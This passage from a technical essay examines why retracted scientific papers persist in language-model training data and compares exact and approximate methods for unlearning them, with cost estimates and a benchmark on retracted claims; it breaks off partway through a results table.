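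The decline can be steeper. Che and colleagues analyse an artificial training procedure whose result depends on whether a text is present but not on how often it appears. If the text makes up a share ω of the source from which the developer draws *n* texts at random, its measured memorisation is multiplied by (1 − ω)ⁿ, the chance that none of those draws produces another copy. When the expected number of other copies is three, about 5% of the original memorisation remains.

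Meeus and colleagues measured the effect in a real language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They took 1,000 unique pairs of questions and answers, and added 100 more pairs in five versions each: the original answer and four copies with one token replaced at random. They trained the model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of the data. Leaving out a unique pair raised the loss on it by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.495 for a pair with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced answers with near-duplicates far better, scoring 0.363 against 0.070 for unique ones on a scale where 1 means identical wording.

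On average, each training set contained only two of the four altered copies, so a little repetition was enough to cut a text's influence by about two thirds. But the copies were nearly identical, and a news story that paraphrases a finding would probably substitute for the paper less well. A well-known paper may have hundreds of such stories and thousands of citations, which could make up for that.

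### How a finding outlives its paper

Retraction does little to stop other articles from repeating a paper's claims. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, searched about two million open-access articles for sentences citing the 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research. They found 13,252 in articles published after the calendar year of the retraction, which gave most authors time to learn of it. Only 722 of these, or 5.4%, were counted as acknowledging the retraction, even though one acknowledgement in an article was enough for all its citing sentences to count. They searched for words such as "retracted" near the citation, so they may have missed a few acknowledgements that were worded differently. Another 28,439 sentences came from articles published before the retraction year, when there was normally no retraction to mention. A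 training corpus can contain the sentences from both periods.

Citations of retracted papers are very unevenly distributed. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found that 53% of a random sample of retracted papers were cited a year or more after retraction. The typical paper had one such citation, while one paper had 637 of the sample's 2,210. Notorious papers also attract more warnings. According to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, 72% of the works that cited Wakefield's vaccine paper between 2011 and 2018 documented its retraction.

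A finding can also become separated from the paper it came from. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of one retracted trial. It found 35 papers that had described the trial's methods or results after the retraction, and 161 more that cited those papers. Of the 161, 23 relied on information from the trial without citing it, so a search for the trial's title would miss them. Sources can also be lost when training data is prepared. Gracia checked 3,001 papers in peS2o, an open collection of scientific papers for training language models, and only three still had a reference list. The collection may therefore contain "attacks fell by 41% (Harlow 2022)" without the reference entry that identifies the paper.

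A systematic review gathers the studies on a question and often combines their results in a meta-analysis, which makes the original finding part of a new number. If a review combined the Harlow trial with three genuine ones and reported a 23% reduction, the false data would be part of the 23%, but a search for "41%" would miss it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from retracted trials. They recalculated 3,902 of the meta-analyses without those trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of them, and its size changed by more than half in 15.7%. Reviews with badly distorted conclusions had supplied evidence to 157 guideline documents. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic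 reviews were corrected after a retraction.

Wikipedia, which many developers include in their training data, is also slow to correct citations of retracted papers. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 such citations in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a proper warning. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or put a warning in the body of the article, not just in the reference list. Citations of papers with many academic citations took longer to correct, and the claims in those papers are the most likely to appear elsewhere in a corpus.

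*Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that papers that received more attention in the news and on social media were retracted sooner but were cited more afterwards. Some of those citations are probably criticism. A critical article is useful to a model if it states the claim and the retraction together, whereas an old news story about a promising herbal remedy only repeats the claim.

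### Leaving a text out and getting it back

A language model can recite a passage word for word even if its training data contained no exact copy of it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested models with between 350 million and 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. The researchers gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them word for word.

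The sequences survived because the deletion had removed only their exact wording and left near-duplicates that differed by a word or a punctuation mark. The team searched the training data for a random sample of these sequences and found a close variant of every one. Many were templates, such as a genealogy site's page with a different surname on each copy, and one was a definition of dyslexia.

Stricter deletion worked better, but it removed 31% of the training data. When the team deleted every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with any of the sequences, the retrained model completed only about 1% of the sequences, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Applying the same rule to one paper would remove far less text than applying it to 151,598 sequences, but the rule would still be far too broad. An 8,000-token trial report contains phrases like "patients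 who received the placebo", so the filter would cut passages from thousands of sound medical papers.

Liu and colleagues measured the 40% on sequences that the first model had already memorised, so it is not the chance that a deleted paper will come back. Choosing memorised sequences favours text with many copies. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the design on another model, software licences and other boilerplate were prominent among the memorised sequences too. Most passages in a scientific paper are unlike such boilerplate. An abstract is more likely to come back, because databases and repositories copy it with small differences in formatting.

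In a further experiment, the team took short texts too recent for the models to have been trained on and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In some versions, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, so hardly any run of the original wording survived. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce one of the originals word for word from such copies. The team designed the copies for this purpose, and ordinary web data didn't produce anything similar in their tests. Still, a corpus can contain the information needed to reproduce a passage even when a search finds no match for it.

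Paraphrases cause the same difficulty for unlearning, the attempt to remove a text's influence by adjusting a trained model instead of retraining it. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on question-and-answer pairs, together with 50 paraphrases of each target pair. They then applied eight unlearning methods to the target alone. In nearly every case, the models still answered the paraphrased questions better than before this training, though less well than before unlearning. The exception was a method that damaged the model too badly for it to answer properly. Models trained with the paraphrases also usually kept more of the target's answer after unlearning than models trained without them.

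Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't meet the definition of unlearning, and that even retraining from scratch can fail. They tested retraining only on image models. After retraining a model without an image but with altered versions of it, they could still reconstruct something close to the original.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on which request the developer was trying to meet. A model retrained without an image has never used it, so the record is gone by definition. The content the researchers recovered came from the similar images. They treat the overlap between similar examples as remaining influence of the target, which makes that influence impossible to remove while any close relative is still in the data. Their argument seems mistaken as a criticism of record deletion, but it is right as a warning to people who expect record deletion to erase content.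 Liu and colleagues also caution that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a given text.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues explore removing the most similar examples along with the target as one remedy for image models. For a retracted paper, that could mean deleting every review, news story and web page that repeats its finding. Whether this is desirable depends on why the journal retracted the paper.

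### What honouring a retraction requires

Gracia matched a list of retracted papers against peS2o by title and year, and estimated that the collection contains about 12,200 of them. The most common reason for retraction is errors or unreliable results, which appear in 27% of the notices. Paper mills or rigged peer review appear in 22%, copied or altered images in 17%, plagiarism in 11%, and repeat publication in 10%. Invented or falsified data, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear "retracted", appears in only 7%. A notice can give several reasons, so the groups overlap, and the count includes a few false matches.

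Thousands of texts discuss the fabricated finding in Wakefield's paper, so leaving the paper itself out of training would hardly change what a model can state about vaccines and autism. Leaving out everything that mentions the claim would also remove the hundreds of works that document the retraction. Honouring the retraction means that the model doesn't present the claim as a finding and can explain what was wrong with the paper, which requires more text about the paper. A less famous fraud is harder to handle because few of the texts that repeat its result include a warning, and a developer would have to supply one.

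The model should also not overcorrect by treating a retraction as evidence that the paper's claim is false. If the Harlow data are invented, the trial provides no evidence about whether sea buckthorn extract helps with migraine, and the model should say so. The same goes for a paper with an honest but serious error, unless the corrected analysis gives evidence against the claim.

For an obscure paper, deleting the record has nearly the same effect as erasing the content. Hsiao and Schneider found no citations for 14% of the retracted papers in PubMed, although some were recent and may have been cited since. If no other text repeats the finding, a new model trained without the paper has nowhere to learn it from. A model already trained on the paper probably can't state the finding either. The paper still influences that model's parameters, but nobody can rely on a finding the model never states.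 The sensible response is to delete the paper from any search index and leave it out of the next corpus. The developer should first check that no other text repeats the finding, since a press release or a health website can spread a result that no scientist has cited.

When a paper is retracted for plagiarism, the finding it copied may still be sound. The retraction withdraws the plagiarist's credit, so a model or search tool can still give the finding but should attribute it to the original paper. Deleting the plagiarised copy from the corpus is harmless and will make little difference to the model, because the model will learn much the same thing from the original.

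Duplicate publication can lead readers to count the same evidence twice. When authors publish one trial of 212 patients in two journals, a reader who misses the overlap sees two trials and 424 patients. Honouring the retraction means keeping the claim but counting the trial once. An answer that describes the claim as "confirmed in two studies" is wrong, and so is a meta-analysis that included both versions. Deleting the duplicate would not correct the meta-analysis or the texts that quote it.

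When peer review was compromised, the paper's claim may still be true. The journal has discovered that nobody independent checked the paper, or that a paper mill probably produced it. Erasing the claim would treat it as false, while leaving it unmarked would imply that someone had checked it. The closest equivalent to the journal's decision is to give the paper no weight as evidence. A system should not base an answer on it alone, and if a user asks about the paper, it should explain that the review process was compromised. Deleting the record is a reasonable way to do this in the next model, but it is a weak remedy when a paper mill has sold many similar manuscripts, because the others may still be in the corpus supporting the same claim.

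Finally, a later study may independently confirm a retracted finding. The claim then has good evidence, and erasing it would make the model less accurate. The system should cite the new study and its figures instead of the retracted one's. Suppose a sound trial finds that sea buckthorn reduces attacks by 15%. The model should keep the claim that the extract helps but drop the 41% figure. In Xu, Fan and colleagues' recalculations, removing retracted trials changed the size of an effect by more than half about twice as often as it reversed its direction, which suggests that correcting the figures matters in practice.

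The difficult part is showing that the confirmation is independent. A meta-analysis that pooled the Harlow trial's data can't confirm it, and neither can a review that took the figure from another review. A developer who counts the texts that agree with each claim will find the most support for the claims that people have copied most often.

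## Exact removal by retraining without the paper

Training the model again without the paper completely removes the influence of the paper's text, though what to do about its claims is a separate decision. The usual objection is that retraining is expensive. Cheaper versions exist, but most work only if the developer prepares for removal before training the original model.

### What "exact" means

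Let *D* be the training corpus and *F* the forget set, the texts whose influence the developer wants to remove. For the Harlow trial, *F* contains every copy of the report. *D* ∖ *F* is the rest of the corpus, called the retain set. Let *A* be the training algorithm, meaning the whole procedure that turns a corpus into a model. An unlearning method *U* takes the trained model, the corpus and the forget set and produces a new model. The method is exact if

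Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *F*) ∈ *M*] = Pr[*A*(*D* ∖ *F*) ∈ *M*]

for every set *M* of possible models. In words, the method must be exactly as likely to produce any given kind of model as training without the paper would be. This is essentially the definition in Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' *Machine Unlearning* (2019).

The definition compares probabilities because training is partly random. The software starts from random parameters and shuffles the documents, and processors working in parallel can finish in a different order each time. Two runs on the same corpus therefore give different models.

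The two-parameter model from earlier shows the consequence. Suppose the retain set has two documents, one with *u* = 1 and *v* = 1, the other with *u* = 0 and *v* = 1, and the correct answer to both is 2. Training on them in that order gives the parameters (1, 1.5), and the reverse order gives (0.5, 1.5). If the software picks the order by tossing a coin, retraining produces each result half the time, and an exact method must do the same. A method that always produced (1, 1.5) would fail, even though retraining could have produced those parameters. Exactness is thus a property of the procedure, and examining a single model cannot establish it.

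A method that only keeps the paper's remaining influence small is not exact removal. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much any one text can affect the model during training. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that this limit has to stay above zero, because at zero the model could not learn from any text.

Retraining from scratch on *D* ∖ *F* is exact by definition, provided that the developer repeats every step that depended on the paper. Besides the main training run, those steps can include generating synthetic training text. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Allen Institute used about 4.9 million processor-hours to generate such text for Olmo 3. If a model trained on the Harlow trial wrote some of that text, the trial could still influence the new model through it.

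### What one run costs

Researchers often assume that retraining a large language model is impractical. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) calls it computationally intractable, and the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive. Olmo 3's developers published their computing budget, so this assumption can be checked for that model.

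The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished version. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour. The three stages that train the model to predict text took 47 of those days. Post-training, which teaches the model to reason and follow instructions, took the other nine. A developer who retrains has to repeat post-training too, because it starts from the parameters that the earlier stages produced.

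The smaller model was much cheaper to train. It processed 7,700 tokens per second on each processor, so training on 5.93 trillion tokens took about 214,000 processor-hours and cost roughly $430,000.

These figures leave out the experiments that led to the final recipe. Developing the whole Olmo 3 family took about 13.2 million processor-hours on more than one type of chip, compared with 1.49 million for the final runs. Someone who retrains can reuse the recipe, so the final runs are the better guide to how much computation retraining needs. Leaving out an 8,000-token paper barely reduces that amount.

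Retraining a model of this kind is therefore expensive but feasible, and a nonprofit laboratory has paid for it once. Commercial models can cost far more, and their developers rarely publish budgets, so the sums below are a lower bound for commercial models.

### Removing many papers in one run

It would not be sensible to spend $2.75 million on a retraining run to remove one obscure paper. One run for each of the 6,844 retraction notices of 2025 would cost $18.8 billion and occupy about 1,050 clusters of 1,024 processors all year. Handling retractions in batches spreads the cost of each run over many papers.

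| When the developer retrains | Cost per year | Cost per retraction | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every retraction | $18.8 billion | $2.75 million | 56 days | 56 days |
| Monthly | $33 million | $4,800 | 71 days | 86 days |
| Quarterly | $11 million | $1,600 | 102 days | 147 days |
| Yearly | $2.75 million | $400 | 239 days | 421 days |

The table assumes that retractions arrive evenly through the year, that each run takes 56 days, and that every retracted paper was in the corpus, though many won't have been. If only a quarter were, the yearly run would cost $1,600 for each paper it removed. For a model a hundred times as expensive as Olmo 3, the $400 per paper would become $40,000.

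Retraining is therefore too expensive for removing one paper at a time, but not for removing papers in batches. If the developer was going to train a new model anyway, the only extra work is finding the files and leaving them out. The new model has to be trained from scratch, because if training continues from the old model's parameters, the paper's effects on them may remain.

Removing retracted papers in batches adds delay. If the developer retrains the model once a year, a paper retracted just after the removal list closes stays in the model for another fourteen months, so the developer needs some other protection during the wait.

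Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024) note in *AI model disgorgement* that retraining, even on identical data, can change a model's behaviour enough to break systems that depend on it. A hospital that has tested one version of a model may not want a replacement every month. This is a reason, besides saving money, to remove retracted papers in larger batches.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

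A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model partway through training. If the developer has one from before the model first trained on the Harlow trial, they can load it and repeat only the remaining steps, leaving out the trial. Unlike subtracting the paper's update, this also removes the paper's effect on every later step.

The checkpoint has to include both the parameters and the running averages that Adam uses to scale each update. The developer also needs a log of every batch to know exactly when the paper first appeared in training.

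In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) built and tested such a system. The software logged the documents in every small batch, the random seed and the learning rate. To delete a document, it loaded the latest suitable checkpoint and replayed the log, replacing the document with dummy text that contributed nothing to the loss. Abdullah X compared the result with a separate run that had the same documents blanked out.

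The replayed model matched that standard bit for bit. In the largest test, which deleted a random 5% of the documents, all 2,775,208,960 values in the model were identical, and so was the Adam optimizer's record. The log was 0.037% of the size of one checkpoint. All tests used a single processor and covered extra training of an existing model, so they don't show that a run on a thousand processors can be replayed as precisely.

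Abdullah X also found that "the model trained without *F*" can mean more than one thing. Blanking out the deleted document leaves later batches unchanged, while moving the other documents up to fill the gap changes those batches and produces different parameters. Either can be a legitimate retraining, so a developer who promises a bit-for-bit match has to state which one they mean. The formal definition is less strict, because it allows the rest of the run to use fresh random choices as long as the possible resulting models have the same probabilities.

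The savings depend on when the paper appears. For *m* papers at random positions in a single pass through the corpus, the expected share of training to repeat is approximately

*m* / (*m* + 1),

even with a checkpoint immediately before the earliest one. One paper means repeating half the run on average, and twenty papers mean repeating 95%. With 6,844 papers spread over the 1.4 million steps of the smaller Olmo 3's main stage, the first would turn up at about step 200. Batching and checkpoints therefore work against each other: the more papers share a run, the less of it a checkpoint can save.

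A developer could reduce the likely amount of retraining by scheduling risky material late, as Achille and colleagues suggest. Science PDFs supply about 14% of the tokens in Olmo 3's main stage. If they all came at the end of that stage, removing any number of them would mean repeating at most that 14%, plus the later stages. But Wei and colleagues found that models memorise late material more strongly, so until the rerun the model would have memorised retracted papers better. Reordering so much data could also make the model worse in other ways.

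### Splitting the corpus into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed limiting how much of the model any document can reach. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), works as follows:

1. Divide the corpus into parts, called shards, and put each document in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save the model before adding each new slice.
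4. To answer a question, run all the models and combine their outputs, for instance by majority vote.
5. To remove a document, find its shard and slice, load the version saved before that slice, and retrain that one model from there.

The other models never trained on the document, so the combined system is exactly what it could have been without that document. With *S* shards of *R* slices each, removing one document is up to *S*(*R* + 1)/2 times faster than retraining everything. For 20 shards of 50 slices, it is up to 510 times faster.

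The advantage shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues calculated a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times for 18 deletions from photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs in a thousand categories, the speed-up was only 1.36 times for 39 deletions. The sharded system also included the right ImageNet category among its top five guesses less often than a single model trained on all the data, by 19.45 percentage points.

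Random deletions soon affect most of the shards. The expected share of shards affected by *m* deletions is 1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᵐ, where *S* is the number of shards. For 20 shards and a single day's 19 retractions, it is 62%. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once deletions reach about three times the number of shards, so handling a year's retractions together would save time only with more than 2,280 shards. Each would hold about 2.6 billion tokens of Olmo 3's main training data, less than the 3.69 billion in its Wikipedia and Wikibooks collection. The system would need thousands of models, each trained on too little text to perform well.

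Small shards reduce accuracy less on simple tasks. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), increasing the number of shards from 5 to 200 made retraining a shard more than fifty times faster and lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 78.6% at judging whether a film review was positive. But that task requires much less knowledge than answering questions about medicine.

Running the system also takes a lot of computation, because every shard's model has to process every query, as *DP2Unlearning* (2025) points out. Twenty models of 7 billion parameters therefore need about as much computation as one of 140 billion. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing applications of SISA to language models mainly cover additional training of a finished model, not the original training on a huge corpus. Some apply sharding only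 to small components added to that model, which makes storage manageable but can't remove a paper that the underlying model was trained on. No form of SISA works on a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee also covers only requests that don't depend on the models' outputs. If people choose deletions after studying the models' answers, their choices can reveal information about the random division, and the result may no longer match a fresh run. Retractions seldom depend on a model's answers, so this limit matters less for them than for other deletion requests.

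Bourtoule and colleagues also showed that a developer who can predict which data are likely to be deleted can reduce retraining by grouping those data together. For retractions, that would mean keeping scientific papers separate from the rest of the training data.

### Modules that can be dropped

FlexOlmo, another Allen Institute project, separates data by source inside a single model. It is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Developers normally train all the experts together, but Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained FlexOlmo's separately so that an owner could withdraw data later.

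The researchers began with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. For each of seven other collections, they copied the model's feed-forward parts and trained the copy on 50 billion tokens from that collection. Training changed only the copy's parameters and its entry in the router, while the original feed-forward parts and the attention layers stayed frozen. Because every copy was trained alongside the same frozen parts, the copies could work together afterwards. One of the seven collections consisted of open-access academic papers.

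The operator removes a collection by deleting its expert and router entry, without further training. No other part of the model was trained on that collection, so its influence is gone. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and performed nearly the same on unrelated tasks.

Separate training lowered quality somewhat. A four-expert version of FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 on a set of standard tests, against 51.5 for an ordinary mixture of experts trained jointly on the same data with twice as much computing. When the two had equal computing budgets, FlexOlmo scored higher, 47.8 to 46.3. The full version, with eight experts, scored 52.4 on a wider set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. But it needs more computing to answer, because 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters are active for each token, against 7 billion in the public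 model.

Retraining the academic expert without the Harlow trial would be a more proportionate response than dropping the whole expert, and probably a cheap one. Training the public model on a trillion tokens took three days on 512 processors. At the same speed, retraining an expert on 50 billion tokens would take about 1,800 processor-hours and cost under $4,000. The real cost would be higher because each expert trains alongside a frozen copy of the original, and a larger collection of papers would raise it further. Even so, retraining monthly looks affordable.

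Shi and colleagues offer an optional final step that tunes the router on public data with all the experts in place, which raises the average score from 51.3 to 52.4. The academic expert then affects the other experts' router entries, so exact removal requires repeating this step without the academic expert. Exact removal also requires that the public web text contain no copy of the paper.

Post-training causes a bigger problem. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found that frozen shared layers work badly at that stage. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 when they could change. The solution was to let each expert change its own copy of the shared layers, then average the copies. Deleting only the expert would leave its data's influence in the averaged layers.

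An average can be undone, however. As *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) shows, if *n* experts have an average parameter value θ̄, removing expert *d* gives

(*n*θ̄ − θ_d) / (*n* − 1).

If three experts have the values 2, 4 and 9, the average is 5. Removing the 9 gives (15 − 9)/2 = 3, the average of 2 and 4. Subtraction works here, unlike in the earlier example, because the experts trained separately and didn't affect each other's updates. It would no longer work if the experts were trained jointly after the averaging.

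An ordinary mixture of experts does not allow data to be removed by deleting an expert. *EMO* (2026) reports that standard models break down when restricted to a subset of their experts, whereas one trained to be modular keeps working. But working well without an expert does not prove that the data has been removed, since it may have influenced the parts that remain.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that makes that trade by design. GRAM trains a shared core and several removable modules in one run. Text on a restricted subject, such as virology, always updates the module for that subject and sometimes updates the core too. In an experiment with an 800-million-parameter model, the probability of updating the core was one half.

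Removing a GRAM module has nearly the same effect as retraining. In a test on children's stories, the model without one topic's module predicted stories on that topic about as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. The figure for a model that had never trained on the topic was 65%, because it had learned much of what it needed from the other stories. The results were also similar in models of up to 5 billion parameters. But the removal is approximate, because the restricted text still has some influence on the core, and the tests removed whole subjects, which are far larger than one paper.

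### Keeping facts outside the parameters

Another approach tries to stop the model from memorising facts. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) used a program to mark facts in Wikipedia text and copy them into a database. An entry might be "Napoleon, birth date: August 15, 1769". The training loss excluded the tokens of the looked-up value, so the model was not trained to predict the date. It learned to write a database query at that point instead. Deleting the entry is then meant to delete the fact.

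The results were good for such small models. One with 382 million parameters wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the statements were correct, after a penalty for short answers. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0%, and Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. The two smaller models were about equal in general language understanding.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether deletion from the database works. They removed facts along with all their known aliases, then asked for them 12,228 times, with the database on and off. With it off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of cases, so the parameters held almost none of these facts. With it on, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of cases for the original database, and in 13.6% for databases to which they had added paraphrased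 entries leading to the same answer. The 13.6% is high given that the model answered only about a third of the questions on those databases correctly when nothing had been deleted.

The Harlow trial would have the same problem. Deleting "Harlow trial, reduction in attacks: 41%" leaves "sea buckthorn, effect on migraine: 41%" in place if the program took that entry from a review. A newer version of the design, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), links each entry to its source document, so an operator could find and delete everything that came from the trial, then decide separately about the reviews. The newer version also stores facts as free text, which suits scientific findings better than fixed categories do.

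Feldman and colleagues built a database of about 2.2 billion entries from Wikipedia and general web text. Their 360-million-parameter model predicted text better than an ordinary model of the same size trained on forty times as much data. It scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on a test of short factual questions. It is unknown whether the design works as well in models hundreds of times larger.

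Even a perfect deletion from the database would not be exact unlearning. The loss excludes the 41% but includes the words around it, and the model uses the 41% as context when it predicts the next words. The trial's descriptions of its patients, placebo and statistics therefore change the parameters as they would in any other model.

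## Approximate unlearning and its test on retracted papers

In approximate unlearning, the developer tries to avoid the cost of retraining by adjusting the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the paper. Qiu and colleagues review more than 180 papers on the subject. Most methods raise the model's error on the forget set, the data to be removed, while keeping it low on a retain set, which in practice is a small sample of the rest of the training data.

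### Training against the paper

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. It moves the parameters so that the loss on a text rises instead of falling. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, so each update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η · *a* · ∇*L*(*F*) − η · *b* · ∇*L*(*R*).

Here *L*(*F*) is the loss on the forget set, *L*(*R*) is the loss on the retain set, and η is the learning rate. The weights *a* and *b* set the balance between forgetting and keeping. For the Harlow trial, the forget set might contain the question "By how much did sea buckthorn reduce migraine attacks?" with the answer "41%", and the retain set might contain questions about other migraine drugs.

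Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. If the model gives the right token a probability *p*, an ordinary training step pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, so the push fades as the model improves. Gradient ascent pushes the score down by the same amount, so the push grows as the model forgets and is strongest once the answer is gone. It is 0.1 when "41" has a probability of 0.9, and 0.999 when the probability has fallen to 0.001. Prenkaj and colleagues explain that if the method is left to run, the parameters diverge and the model's text becomes incoherent. The retain term counteracts this, but mainly for knowledge that resembles the retain set.

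Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, uses a forget loss that levels off:

*L*ₙₚₒ = −(2/β) · log σ(β · log(*p*₀/*p*)).

Here *p* is the probability the current model assigns to the unwanted answer, and *p*₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1, and β controls how soon the loss levels off. As *p* shrinks, σ approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero, so shrinking *p* further reduces the loss less and less. With β = 0.3, the gradient is 40% as large as in gradient ascent when *p* has fallen to a hundredth of *p*₀, and 12% as large at a ten-thousandth. Developers usually add a retain term, λ · *L*(*R*), as in gradient difference. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and uses the average log-probability per token.

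These losses don't specify what the model should say in place of the unlearned answer. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, questioned models that had unlearned facts about a singer's legal guardianship. Some replied with strings of repeated words, and others invented scandals. A model that had unlearned the Harlow trial in this way might replace 41% with another made-up percentage. Training the model to refuse avoids this problem, but "I don't know" is still a poor answer for someone who needs to know that a journal retracted the trial.

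### Scrambling the model's internal activations

Other methods target the activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next while the model processes a text. The best known is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It adjusts the parameters around one layer to minimise

‖*h*(*F*) − *c* · *u*‖² + α · ‖*h*(*R*) − *h*₀(*R*)‖².

*h* stands for the adjusted model's activations and *h*₀ for the original model's. *u* is a random direction, *c* sets how far along it the activations should go, and α weights the second part. The first part pushes the activations on forget texts towards a meaningless target, so later layers receive noise. The second part keeps the activations on retain texts close to their original values.

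The scrambling only helps if a question triggers it. Peleg and colleagues tested this with 25 facts about the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They asked about each fact directly, in reverse (giving the fact and asking for the shuttle) and indirectly (without naming the shuttle). They worded each question 15 ways and counted a fact as known if any wording elicited it. After RMU, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters revealed only 4% of the facts when asked directly, which on its own would suggest near-perfect forgetting. The figure was 80% with the indirect questions included and 100% for the reversed questions.

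### Leaving the parameters alone

Prenkaj and colleagues change activations without changing the model itself. They find the neurons in the last few layers whose activity varies most across the forget set, and train a small network to multiply each by a gate between 0 and 1:

*h*′ⱼ = *g*ⱼ · *h*ⱼ.

Prenkaj and colleagues tested the gates on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. The gates averaged between 0.01 and 0.06 on questions the model should forget, and between 0.79 and 0.85 on the others. In a separate test on real people, adversarial questions recovered much less knowledge than they did with rival methods. The researchers conclude that the knowledge is gone, not just harder to reach. But they never altered the original parameters, so anyone who detaches the gates recovers all of it.

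Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, correct the large model's output with two small models. One small model trains on the forget set and the other doesn't. The software then adjusts the probability of each possible next token:

new probability ∝ *P* · (*q*/*p*)ᵅ.

*P* is the large model's probability, *p* is that of the small model trained on the forget set, and *q* is that of the small model that wasn't. α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model gives "41" a probability of 0.60, while the small models give it 0.30 (*p*) and 0.03 (*q*). With α = 1 and all other tokens treated as one, the correction lowers the large model's probability to about 0.10.

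On TOFU, this method did better than all the earlier methods Merchant and Levy compared, and many settings gave results statistically indistinguishable from a retrained model's. It was weaker at stopping a model from reciting news articles word for word. Running two small models of *n* parameters each beside a large one of *N* adds 2*n*/*N* to the computation, or 6% for a pair of 1-billion-parameter models beside one of 32 billion. Merchant and Levy also trained the large model to imitate its own corrected output, after which the small models are no longer needed.

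If the second small model trains on the reviews and health websites that repeat the Harlow figure, it will also give "41" a high probability. The ratio *q*/*p* then stays close to 1, and the method makes almost no correction. Like retraining, it then removes the influence of the trial's own text but not its claim.

TOFU also makes unlearning look easier than it is. The model learns TOFU's fictitious facts in a short final round of training, and the two-parameter example showed that the last thing a model trained on is the easiest to undo. A model normally trains on a journal article much earlier, and also trains on other texts that support it.

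### SciUnlearn

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested unlearning on real retracted papers. Their benchmark, SciUnlearn, has separate parts for computer science, medicine and retracted work. For the last part, they searched the Retraction Watch database for papers that journals had retracted after 2024 and that were also in Dolma, an open corpus built to train the Allen Institute's models. GPT-5 extracted the main claims from each paper and wrote eight questions about each claim in four formats:

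- multiple choice
- true or false
- a blank to fill, with the options given
- an assertion and a reason, where the model judges both and decides whether the reason explains the assertion

The retracted part covers 141 claims from 91 papers.

Paul and colleagues divided the questions about each claim into two sets with different wording. They trained a model to forget one set and then tested it on both. Accuracy should fall on both sets if unlearning removes the claim, but only on the set used in training if it just blocks particular questions. To check whether unlearning damaged other knowledge, they also asked about claims in a related paper that the retracted one cites, and about background details in the retracted paper itself.

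The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer. The last column is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Both methods used a retain term.

| Model | Method | Trained on | Set 1 | Set 2 | Cited papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
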